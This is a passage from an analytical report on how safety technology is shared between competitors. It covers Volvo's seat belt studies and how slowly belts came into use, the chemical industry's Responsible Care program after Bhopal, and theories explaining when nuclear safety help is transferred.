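Volvo also gave its competitors evidence that the belt worked. In *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, Bohlin (1967) compared 37,511 belted and unbelted people in the front seats, mostly in two car models. Nearly all the cars had belts, but on average only 26 percent of the belts were in use. The belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90 percent, depending on the speed and the type of injury. Unbelted people died at all speeds, but no belted person died in a crash below 60 miles an hour.

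The Press' *Value of Belts* (1968), a New Zealand newspaper article, reports that three of the 51 people killed were wearing belts. If belts had made no difference, about 13 of them should have been wearing one. The gap is too large to be chance, though the calculation is rough and overstates the belt's benefit if some of the dead were in the back, where few people had belts.

The study had several weaknesses. Volvo was evaluating its own product, and its employees collected the data. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973), a follow-up under the same conditions, explains that an investigation began when an owner brought a damaged car to a dealer for repair under guarantee, where a Volvo employee questioned the customer. The method therefore covered only fairly new cars and relied on people's accounts of their own belt use.

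People who chose to wear belts may also have differed from those who did not. Bohlin found that older people wore them more often. Older people are more easily injured, which would make the belt look less effective than it was, but they may also have had milder crashes, which would make it look more effective. The finding about 60 miles an hour also depended on only three deaths among belt wearers. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, later complained that belt studies in general used biased data and rarely reported how precise their results were.

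Volvo's later studies support a more modest claim. Bohlin suspected that customers in the 1967 study had often not reported bruises and strains. When investigators recorded every injury, the average reduction fell to 32 percent in the 1973 study and 24 percent in data from 1974 to 1976. In the 1974 to 1976 data, however, the reduction for severe and fatal injuries was 68 percent. The overall reduction can be smaller because a person saved by a belt may still have a broken rib, which counts as an injury.

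The 1967 study was also stronger evidence for seat belts in general than for Bohlin's three-point design. The Press mentions a British report that found little difference in effectiveness between three-point and diagonal belts.

Popular accounts have since exaggerated the result. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* claims that all 37,511 people wore belts and that none died.

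Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping to inspire the American rule that new cars must have lap and shoulder belts in the front seats. Bohlin made a narrower claim, writing that American regulators were deciding in 1967 whether to keep a requirement for an upper-body strap and that his results helped persuade them to keep it. He thought the study also played a decisive part in Australia's decision to make people wear belts.

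### Fitting and wearing

People often started wearing seat belts long after carmakers began fitting them. The table gives the share of people wearing belts, usually in the front seats. The Volvo figures come from the company's own studies, so they are not directly comparable with roadside counts.

| Year | Fitting | Wearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Volvo, front seats, Scandinavia | |
| 1963 | Volvo, front seats, United States | |
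| 1965–66 | | 25–30% in Volvos in Sweden |
| 1968 | United States requires lap and shoulder belts in the front of new cars | |
| 1969 | Sweden requires three-point belts in front seats, from that model year | About 40% in Volvos in Sweden by 1971–72 |
| 1970 | | Victoria, Australia, passes a wearing law: about 25% before, about 75% after |
| 1974 | West Germany requires belts in new cars | |
| 1975 | | Swedish wearing law: about 70% before in recent Volvos, about 95% in Volvos after |
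| 1976 | | West German wearing law without a fine: still only about 60% in 1984 |
| 1978 | | United States, no wearing law: 18.5% |
| 1984 | | West Germany adds a fine: over 90% after |
| 1984 | | New York passes a wearing law: about 16% before, 57% soon after, then about 46% |
| 2024 | | United States: about 91% |

Sweden is the clearest example of people having seat belts but not wearing them. By 1962, years before any law required a belt, the road authorities estimated that more than 60 percent of Swedish cars had some kind of belt in front. Several years later, most people in the front seats of Volvos still did not wear theirs.

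The American fitting rule did not require Bohlin's continuous strap. Until the 1974 models, many American cars had a lap belt and a shoulder strap that drivers had to fasten separately, and few drivers fastened both. *Lap-Shoulder Restraint Effectiveness in The United States* (1971) found only 160 crashes in General Motors' files in which people had worn both. Of those wearers, 99 percent had minor injuries or none.

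Seat belt laws worked best when drivers expected to be fined for breaking them. According to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, critics of Germany's 1976 law saw it as an attack on personal freedom or doubted that belts worked. Belt use rose from about 60 to over 90 percent only after August 1984, when the government introduced a fine of 40 marks. New York's law included fines from the start, but belt use slipped back once the initial publicity died down.

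### Why a free design spread slowly

The patent fee was never the main obstacle to the spread of Bohlin's design. Vattenfall's diagonal belt was the most common car belt in Sweden and much of Europe until the mid-1960s, even though, according to the Swedish belt maker Autoliv, a manufacturer made it under license. Bohlin's design was free, but in those years it was used almost only in Volvos. Klippan didn't adopt it until 1964. Bohlin complained that several belt makers chose the Y layout because it was simpler to install and easier to market.

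Belts had faced more basic problems in the United States. A history written for NHTSA in the late 1970s lists the barriers of 1955 as poor design, high cost, trouble with installation, and the lack of any sales effort or public information campaign. A free patent removes a royalty, but the carmaker still has to buy the webbing and buckles and strengthen the body where the belt attaches. If customers don't ask for belts, a company that adds them raises its costs with no commercial return.

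Styling was also an obstacle. Many American cars of the period were hardtops, which had no pillar between the front and rear side windows, and so no obvious place for a mounting behind the driver's shoulder.

Carmakers also feared that belts would make driving seem unsafe. When Vattenfall asked its vehicle suppliers to add belts in the 1950s, they showed little interest and, according to Vattenfall, argued that belts would frighten motorists. Volvo changed its mind after Stig Lindgren, a surgeon who advised Vattenfall, talked to Engellau. A carmaker acting alone might well have lost sales by mentioning crashes, but a rule that applied to every carmaker removed that risk, because customers could no longer take a belt as a sign that one make was more dangerous than another.

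Even drivers who had belts found them a nuisance. Bohlin recalls that the early ones were hard to adjust and often lay on the floor getting dirty. Wearing one could put some of the controls out of reach, and some people disliked feeling tied down. Reels that let the belt move freely and lock only in an emergency solved several of these problems. Volvo found that the reels increased belt use by about 25 percent, and that a "fasten seat belt" reminder increased it by more than 60 percent. Rear passengers were harder to persuade. In 1975 only about 6 percent of those in Swedish Volvos wore belts, because many believed the rear seat was safe enough without one.

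American regulators tried to force people to wear seat belts. Under their rules, many 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement the same year. Laws requiring people to wear belts came a decade later, starting with New York's, and carmakers lobbied for them to avoid having to install airbags or automatic belts. In July 1984 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to phase in one or the other, but promised to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws.

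By 1979, when Bohlin's American patent was due to expire, no state had passed a law requiring adults to wear seat belts. Enforcing the patent could therefore have delayed American carmakers only during years when most of their customers would have left the belt unfastened. A fee might have mattered more in Sweden and Australia, where drivers were wearing belts by then. Volvo Group claims that the belt has saved at least a million lives. That may be about right, but most of those lives cannot be credited to the decision not to charge.

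### Whether belted drivers took more risks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that American safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the required safety equipment. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict deaths without the rules, and found that the actual total in the following years was no lower than predicted. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians did, and that there were more nonfatal accidents. He concluded that drivers had used their extra protection to drive less carefully. This is the best-known claim of risk compensation, which American officials had also feared when they discussed locks for Soviet weapons.

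If wearing belts made drivers more careless, the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit to the drivers themselves. Lemelson-MIT cites an official American estimate that three-point belts cut the risk of death in a crash by at least 45 percent. At that rate, belted drivers would need to have about 80 percent more equally severe crashes to face the same risk of dying as they did without belts. But a driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so any increase in careless driving would put them at greater risk.

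Peltzman's data were poorly suited to testing seat belts. They covered the years after carmakers had to fit belts but before most Americans wore them, and an unworn belt gives a driver no reason to speed. His totals also mixed new cars with the many older ones still on the road. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, used crash data from North Carolina and estimated that there were 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in cars of the 1966 to 1968 model years, and 25 to 30 percent fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. These estimates are evidence that the equipment protected people inside the cars, as Peltzman's figures over time also suggested, but they don't show what happened to pedestrians.

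Volvo's studies have a similar gap. After Sweden made wearing seat belts compulsory, the share of drivers in Volvo's crash sample with severe or fatal injuries fell by 45 percent. That is about the drop expected if belts prevent 68 percent of such injuries and wearing rises from 50 to 90 percent. But the sample included only people who had crashed, so it could not be used to tell whether belted drivers crashed more often.

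Sweden's national death totals were disappointing at first. About 640 people a year had died in Swedish cars in the five years before the law. The number was 620 in 1975, and Bohlin expected about 670 for 1976. He attributed the poor result to Sweden's already low death rate and the many people who had worn belts voluntarily. An official analysis with data through 1978 later credited the law with a reduction of some 12 percent, a real gain but much smaller than the reduction in crash injuries that Volvo had reported.

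Adrian Lund and Paul Zador tested this more directly by observing drivers in Newfoundland, Canada, where a 1982 law raised belt wearing from 16 to 77 percent. They measured drivers' speed, following distance and behavior at yellow lights, and compared the results with those from Nova Scotia, which had no such law. They found no sign that the newly belted drivers took more risks.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav returned to the question in 2003, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, using data on seat belt use in all American states from 1983 to 1997. Comparing belt use with deaths can mislead, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore focused on changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points,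 compared with about 11 for laws that let police issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else.

They found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and did not significantly increase deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which should have risen if Peltzman was right. But the benefit was smaller than the government assumed. A 10 percent rise in belt use cut deaths in cars by a little over 1 percent. If half of all people already wore belts and a belt prevented 45 percent of deaths, the same rise should have cut them by about 3 percent. One likely reason is that the people who obey a new belt law are mostly careful drivers who were already unlikely to crash badly, while the most reckless still don't wear belts.

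## The chemical industry's Responsible Care program after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more. Five years later, the companies that made most of America's chemicals had joined Responsible Care, a program in which competitors agreed to follow common safety and environmental codes and to help each other do so. Unlike Volvo, which gave its rivals one design and asked for nothing in return, the chemical companies asked each other to change how they ran their plants. Those changes cost more than adopting Volvo's design, and it was easier for a company to pretend it had made them.

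### How one company's accident hurt its rivals

Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called the leak "an industry issue" and not just his company's. He had an obvious reason to say so, but his competitors agreed. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled realizing that even a company with a perfect record would suffer if another had an accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything associated with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

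King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a company could do little for its reputation by improving only its own plants.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, and tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each one. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 percent. The company that had the accident lost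 about 1.4 percent on average over the whole period, so for a few years its rivals lost nearly as large a share of their value as it did, which gave them a financial reason to want its plants to be safer.

### A Canadian idea

The program's origins slightly predate the disaster. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care timeline* begins in 1983, when the Canadian government commissioned 12 industry leaders to study how it should regulate their industry. Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian chemical trade association, asked its members to sign a statement of guiding principles, which became the basis of Responsible Care. The association launched the program under that name in 1985, according to its *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. A panel of academics, environmentalists and local residents began meeting the next year, and its advice helped shape the program's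 six codes.

After Bhopal, American companies had a reason to copy the Canadian guidelines. The Chemical Institute of Canada reports that Bélanger briefed Union Carbide's head office during the company's internal review, and that the American industry adopted the guidelines in 1988. King and Lenox say that members of the American trade association ratified the program in October 1989. Both dates could be right if the association's leaders adopted the program before the members ratified it. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still credits Bélanger in *Celebrating 40 Years of Responsible Care*.

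### What the companies shared

Every member of the American association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbors, pollution, employee health, transport, customers' use of products, and process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions during manufacture. They specified what a company had to manage but not what results it had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum reduction. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

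Most of this advice was easy to separate from trade secrets, since a company can explain how it investigates leaks or warns its neighbors without revealing how it makes its products. King and Lenox thought the largest companies might go further and share proprietary technology with poor performers, if a better reputation for the whole industry was worth more to them than keeping the technology secret.

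Companies also shared know-how in person. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where a plant manager with a problem could find somebody who had already solved it. The tenth principle committed members to offer this kind of help, and the trade press reported that large companies were assisting small ones. Two of the codes called for members to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, so some of the help reached companies outside the program.

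The industry already had Chemtrec, a center founded in 1972 that connects emergency crews with experts on the chemicals they are dealing with. A fire crew at a leaking tank truck needs to know immediately whether water will make things worse, and the person who knows may work for a competitor of the truck's owner. After Bhopal, the association improved the center and the arrangements for companies to help each other in emergencies.

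The peer review was gentle, and one of the association's board members called it a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each year a company assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Executives compared their progress at closed meetings, and the association believed that embarrassment in front of colleagues was its best way to get lagging companies to improve.

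### The Center for Chemical Process Safety

Companies also share technical methods and lessons from incidents through the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded in 1985 in response to Bhopal. A Responsible Care code may require a company to look for ways a reactor could overheat. Through the center, the company's engineers can learn how other firms look for these hazards and what those firms had missed when their own reactors overheated.

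A company that learns a method at the center gets safer plants if it uses the method and very little otherwise, so it has little reason to pretend to use it. Responsible Care also offered a better public image, which a company could enjoy without doing the work. Many large companies take part in both, so their effects are hard to separate. The evaluations below compare Responsible Care members with non-members and do not test the center's work.

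### Why a member might do nothing

Free riding means benefiting from a shared reputation without doing the work that earns it. Suppose that safety work costing one company $1 million adds $10 million to the value of the industry's reputation, spread evenly over 180 companies. The company gets back only about $56,000. Unless the work also pays off inside its own plants, the company does better to sign the codes and skip the work. A large company that received a fifth of the reputation gain would get $2 million, and might do the work even if nobody else did.

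King and Lenox found that large companies, well-known companies and those that mainly made chemicals were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. So were companies that polluted more than others of their size and type, as one would expect if some joined to deflect criticism. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this problem adverse selection and distinguishes it from moral hazard, in which a company reduces its efforts after joining because nobody checks. Gunningham (1994), in the Australian study *Policing Pollution*, had warned of such collective action problems before anyone tested the program statistically.

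Companies can also free ride without joining. Nash, writing on trade association codes, notes that non-members can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying. The stock market results support her. After Responsible Care started, the average accident no longer measurably harmed other companies' share prices, mainly because investors reacted less to accidents at members' plants. Non-members benefited from this as much as members did.

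Barnett and King think openness about risks explains the change. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and a city manager who had visited an Exxon plant said he had lost some of his fears, though he didn't expect all skepticism to disappear. Other things also changed around 1990, so the timing can't prove that the program calmed investors. Barnett and King tested one alternative explanation, that memories of Bhopal were fading, and found no sign of it. Either good public relations or safer plants can reassure investors, so share prices can't show whether members' plants had improved.

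### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox looked for an answer in the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their study, published in 2000, covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were in the program. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

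Emissions fell faster across the industry after the program began, mostly among non-members. Their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. In a second test, King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with those of plants of similar size and type, and members again improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for permanent differences between companies. They were therefore fairly confident that the program had not made members improve faster, but less sure that it had slowed them down.

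Responsible Care may have influenced companies outside the program rather than its members. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn attention to those companies, which then came under pressure to clean up. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period.

A bigger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution were the ones that joined, a simple comparison makes the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow plant in New Jersey that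 comes under local pressure to clean up. That pressure may make Dow more likely to join, but it does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then becomes cleaner or dirtier than similar plants, the program is a more plausible cause.

The program looked worse with this method, which estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain, since the earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found an increase of only 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee, and only in some of its calculations. The method also fails if companies copy clean technology from one of their plants to another, because pressure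 in New Jersey would then reduce pollution in Louisiana too. However, neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* define a reportable accident as one that kills somebody or puts at least three people in the hospital.

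The estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution affects a company's accidents only by making it more likely to join Responsible Care. That may be wrong, because a plant that replaces leaky valves to satisfy a pollution inspector may also become less likely to catch fire, and the method would then attribute that improvement to the program. Oddly, the estimated reduction in accidents involving process safety or violations of the program's codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the reduction in accidents of all kinds. If the first group is part of the second, either other accidents increased or the estimates are imprecise.

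Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared members with non-members that resembled them in the available data, and estimated that the program prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be a reduction of about 15 percent if the underlying accident rate was the same as in the first calculation. This lower estimate is safer to rely on, although members may still have been more careful in ways the data did not record. Even the smaller effect would save $180 million a year, in an industry whose accidents cost it $3 billion to $5 billion.

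A program could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its workers and lowers its share price, so managers have a strong reason to apply what they learn about preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and cutting them often requires expensive equipment. King and Lenox note that pollution hurts the company mainly through its reputation, which advertising can also improve. Companies are therefore more tempted to free ride on pollution than on accidents. Shared advice may also help more with accidents, because they are so rare that few plants can learn about them from their own experience.

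### What certification and the threat of expulsion changed

The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently violated the program, but King and Lenox reported in 2000 that it had never done so. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing each other. Expulsion is also a poor safety measure because the expelled company keeps making chemicals but no longer attends the meetings that might have improved it, and its next accident can still hurt the other companies.

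The industry replied to King and Lenox that they had studied a program that no longer existed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie, who spoke for the program, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program required outside verification. He also noted that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had just recognized Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. His main point was fair, because the data in both pollution studies end before the reforms took effect, though the summit's praise is not evidence about emissions. The critics may have helped bring about the reforms. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program.

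From 2005, every American member had to get certified by an outside auditor. Two studies tested the effect by comparing how members and non-members changed after that year. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period.

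The emissions result damages the industry's case more than the accident result does. Serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement could easily go undetected, and if members already had fewer of them, certification had fewer left to prevent. Plants report emissions every year, so a large improvement should have been visible. One possible reason none appeared is that auditors can certify a company for having the right procedures without checking whether it pollutes less.

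The American nuclear power industry had a stronger form of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such backing from a regulator. The nuclear industry was also easier to organize because it had fewer companies and they competed less.

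### Present reach and government rules

Responsible Care now operates in 73 countries and includes 96 of the 100 largest chemical producers, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care*. Some national programs demand more than others. *Voluntary Codes*, a book with a case study of the Canadian program, notes that many countries' trade associations did not make Responsible Care a condition of membership.

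Canadian members must report all workplace injuries and substance releases every year. These figures can show whether members are improving, but only a comparison with similar companies outside the program can show whether the program is the reason. None of the evaluations described above uses data from after 2010, so they cannot show whether members are safer than their competitors today.

American plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow the Environmental Protection Agency's accident prevention rules, whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care. In 2024 the agency tightened these rules and required an outside audit after a serious accident. In March 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would reconsider the changes. If it drops the audit requirement, companies could again audit themselves after such an accident.

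## What made these transfers succeed or fail

The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What the donor shared | Separability | Tacit knowledge needed | What the recipient feared | Legal position | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | High for the idea | Little to understand it, much more to build a lock | Little, since it received no hardware | Officials kept to public information | Soviet weapons later had locks, but the American influence is unproven |
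| France, 1970s | Safety talks, and probably negative guidance later | Medium for procedures, low for warhead advice | Considerable | Exposing weak points and looking dependent | Atomic Energy Act limited the talks | French officials said their designs benefited |
| Russia, 1990s | Blankets, containers, monitoring and dismantlement methods | High for blankets, lower for containers | Considerable | Spying and loss of secrets | 1994 agreement allowed unclassified exchanges | The military worked on introducing some of the monitoring technology |
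| China, 1990s | Ways to guard nuclear material, but no locks | High for material accounting, low for locks | Moderate for accounting, high for locks | Revealing data on its tests | Treaty ban on assistance did not apply, but American secrecy rules did | A 1998 demonstration, with wider use that Americans could not check |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Fences, detectors and training, but no locks | High for fences, low for locks | Moderate for training, high for locks | A kill switch and exposure of weapon sites | Government lawyers ruled out locks | Staff screening is documented, but use of the equipment is mostly hidden |
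| Collision warnings | Predictions of close passes | High for one warning, lower for a full catalog | Little | Little from receiving a warning | A 2009 law allowed sharing | China checked a warning in 2010 and sent one in 2025 |
| Volvo | A belt design | Very high | Little | Extra cost and frightened customers | Free use of the patent | Nearly universal in the end |
| Responsible Care | Codes, advice and lessons from accidents | Mostly high | Considerable | Paying for work that others skip | Antitrust law limited punishment | Probably fewer accidents, but no drop in pollution |

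No single factor explains the results. Almost every factor favored the seat belt, yet it took decades to come into wide use. Russian and American weapons scientists made progress even though much of their subject was secret.

### Ding's theory of working contact

Earlier scholars mostly explained American decisions to share or withhold safety technology by the donor's motives, such as fear of political attacks at home or of encouraging other countries to build nuclear weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the technology's complexity matters too. A donor can convey a simple safety idea in a speech, but complex safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, so scientists have to explain it in person without revealing their weapon secrets, which takes trust and practice. Ding therefore expects transfers of complex technology to succeed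 only where the two countries' scientists already have strong working ties.

He tests this on four cases that differ in the complexity of the technology and the strength of contact with American scientists. The Soviet Union got a simple idea in 1961–1963 without much contact. China (1990–1999) and Pakistan (1998–2003) wanted complex technology but had weak contact, and they did not get it. Russia (1994–2007) had strong contact and received complex help. No case combines simple technology with strong contact, but his theory would predict sharing there too.

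Ding relies on archives and 20 interviews with people with inside knowledge. He notes that some participants could not understand the resistance. John Morse, a former Pentagon official, wrote of the proposed French safety talks in 1971, "I find it hard to understand why we have not pressed this matter before." Such remarks suggest that good motives were not always enough, but they don't show that a lack of contact was the obstacle. In the French case, much of the delay came from the need to brief Congress.

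The Russian case best shows how earlier contact might help a transfer succeed. In the joint test measurements of 1988, the two sides practiced solving a technical problem without revealing secrets, which prepared them to discuss warhead safety in 1993. Americans and Chinese had toured each other's laboratories but had no comparable experience of working together.

### Other explanations for the same cases

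Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of contact, because the countries differed in many other ways. Russia was moving warheads while its weapon institutes ran out of money, so Washington had more reason to help. U.S. officials worried about Chinese espionage, and Congress acted on that worry after the Cox report. U.S. government lawyers concluded that sharing locks with Pakistan would violate the Nonproliferation Treaty.

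Neither the Cox report nor the legal advice explains both refusals. Washington had turned China down long before the report, and the treaty's ban on assistance did not cover China. Ding's theory explains both refusals with one factor. But distrust of the recipient government would explain them just as well, and might also explain why contact was weak.

Some of the difference between the Russian and Chinese cases may also come from what each country asked for. China asked for locks that go inside a warhead, whereas the equipment in the Russian exchange stayed outside it. The public record of that exchange doesn't show Russia receiving American lock technology. The vault sensors and accounting software that the Americans demonstrated near Beijing in 1998 were closer to the help Russia got than to the locks China wanted.

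The claim that contact with China was weak is also debatable. Hecker dates scientific cooperation between the two countries to the early 1970s, with nuclear science and civilian nuclear safety following soon after. Ding could fairly answer that visits and basic science differ from solving a sensitive problem together. This distinction makes his theory more plausible but harder to test, because joint work on weapon safety is very close to the result he wants to explain. The 1988 experiment partly avoids this difficulty because it was about measuring nuclear tests and came before the warhead exchange.

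Trust between scientists also depends on politics. The experiment needed the approval of both governments, and in 2003 Russian politicians stopped new contracts between people who had worked together for a decade. With China, contact has outlasted official cooperation. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes work between Stanford University and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020, which drew on old ties between scientists and covered protection against nuclear terrorism. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization, and two Chinese bodies held expert talks at the training center near Beijing, although NTI (2026) acknowledges that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. None of this has led Washington to share locks. These episodes show that contact can achieve little without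 political support, which is consistent with Ding, who doesn't claim that contact is enough by itself.

The best test of Ding's argument would be a case in which a government approved complex help for a country whose weapon scientists had little contact with its own. France comes close. Nixon approved the safety talks before the specialists met, which suggests that political approval can create contact as well as follow it. However, France was an ally, and its safety practice was already good. Pakistan gives Ding some support, because the United States approved sensors and Pakistan declined the equipment it found intrusive. Working contact between specialists might have eased Pakistan's suspicion.

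The cases make it likely that contact helps when transferring complex technology, but they don't show that a lack of contact was the main reason the United States refused China and Pakistan.

### What the donor stands to gain and lose

The alternative is to explain each decision by what the donor stood to gain or lose. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), written by American military officers studying at Harvard, argued for giving new nuclear states technical aid, training and advice on command and control, but only after they had acquired the bomb. The officers expected this help to prevent accidents, shorten a new arsenal's risky "nuclear adolescence", and give Washington influence that it might later use to limit or reverse the weapons program.

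Frketic and colleagues expected critics to say that sharing nuclear safety technology encourages proliferation, breaks the law or reveals American secrets, and replied that the United States had overcome all these problems before. That was too optimistic even in 1996, when China had been asking for locks without success since 1982. They also suggested that past help had contributed to the absence of accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonations, but China never got the locks and has had no publicly known accidental detonation either. The hope that help would bring influence over recipients also has little support. American officials considered suspending the safety talks with France to put pressure on it, and years of help did not stop Pakistan from developing a battlefield missile.

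Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, use formal models to ask when the United States should condemn a new nuclear state, strike it or assist it. They start from the problem that a country denied critical materials by export controls may build a bomb anyway, and a less safe one. Condemnation keeps up the pressure to disarm, a strike would keep the country from becoming a nuclear power, and assistance gives up on disarmament and tries to make the arsenal safer.

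Their main result is that the right choice depends on three things. The first is whether the United States is a purist, which puts preventing proliferation first, or a pragmatist, which is more willing to manage weapons that already exist. The second is the new nuclear state's size, friendliness toward the United States and tolerance for risk. The third is whether that state has no weapon yet, has one but hasn't deployed it, is in the deployment phase, or has fully deployed.

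Feaver and Niou treat dealings with a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a signaling game, in which each side infers from the other's actions what kind of opponent it faces. In an equilibrium of such a game, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. North Korea prefers the equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, whatever kind of opponent the United States is. The United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys its weapons, whatever kind of opponent North Korea is, so each side tries to steer the game toward the equilibrium it prefers. An offer of safety help could affect North Korea's guess about whether the United States is willing to attack.

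A later model, in Benson and Wen (2012), *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, shows how payoffs can settle such a choice. A powerful country gets a payoff of 1 if its rival has no nuclear weapons and the country has paid nothing to bring that about. If a rival that strongly wants weapons builds and keeps them, the payoff is 1 − w, where w is the harm or worry they cause. The payoff is 1 − c if the country attacks an armed rival, where c is the cost of the war, and 1 − x if the rival accepts a payment x to disarm.

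Benson and Wen do not include safety help, but it is easy to add for a rival that everyone knows is armed. Let s be the reduction in harm if the rival uses the help, a the chance that it does, and k the cost of giving it, including lost secrets, political attacks and encouragement to other countries. The payoff from helping is then

1 − w + as − k

Helping beats doing nothing when a × s is greater than k. Suppose that w is 0.4, a war would cause a loss of 0.6, and the rival would want 0.5 to disarm. Doing nothing then gives a payoff of 0.6, attacking gives 0.4, and paying the rival gives 0.5. If s is 0.1, k is 0.03 and the rival is certain to use the help (a = 1), helping gives 0.67 and is the best choice. If there is only a 20% chance that the rival will use it (a = 0.2), helping gives 0.59, and the donor should do nothing.

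The example shows why a donor cares about what happens after the handover. It incurs much of the downside as soon as it reveals a secret, but benefits only if the recipient uses the help. The help could even increase harm if the recipient responds by taking more risks. In Benson and Wen's model, the powerful country is more willing to pay when inspectors can verify whether its rival has armed, because it is less likely to waste its money. By the same logic, donors should be more generous when they can see the help in use. The United States nonetheless helped Pakistan for years with very little opportunity to see how Pakistan used the help.

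This account fits the collision warnings well, since each one costs almost nothing and protects American satellites too. It also makes sense of the argument over India and Pakistan. In 1998 Talbott feared that accepting the two countries as nuclear powers would tempt others to follow, a view close to that of Feaver and Niou's purist. Wolf, who in 2002 wanted to help the two countries manage the dangers, was close to Feaver and Niou's pragmatist.

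The cost-benefit account is weak because it can explain almost any decision after the fact. If Washington refuses a transfer, one can say the costs must have looked too high. Ding's theory makes a more specific prediction, so it can be wrong. The two are compatible, because contact between scientists can lower k by helping them avoid secrets, and raise a by helping them fit the equipment to the recipient's needs.

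### Is separability necessary or sufficient?

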